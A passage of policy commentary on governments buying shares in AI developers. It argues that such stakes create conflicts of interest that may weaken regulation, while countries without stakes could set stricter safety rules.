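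Other countries could buy shares, as Norway's fund has, or take stakes in their own developers, as India was reportedly considering with the AI company Sarvam. Few of them have a frontier firm to own, and poor countries have little money to invest in foreign ones. But a government without shares in an AI firm avoids the conflict of interest that they create. If an American fund made Congress reluctant to regulate, countries without shares in American AI firms might set the strictest rules on their models, and Americans would benefit when a firm found it cheaper to build one safe model for everybody.
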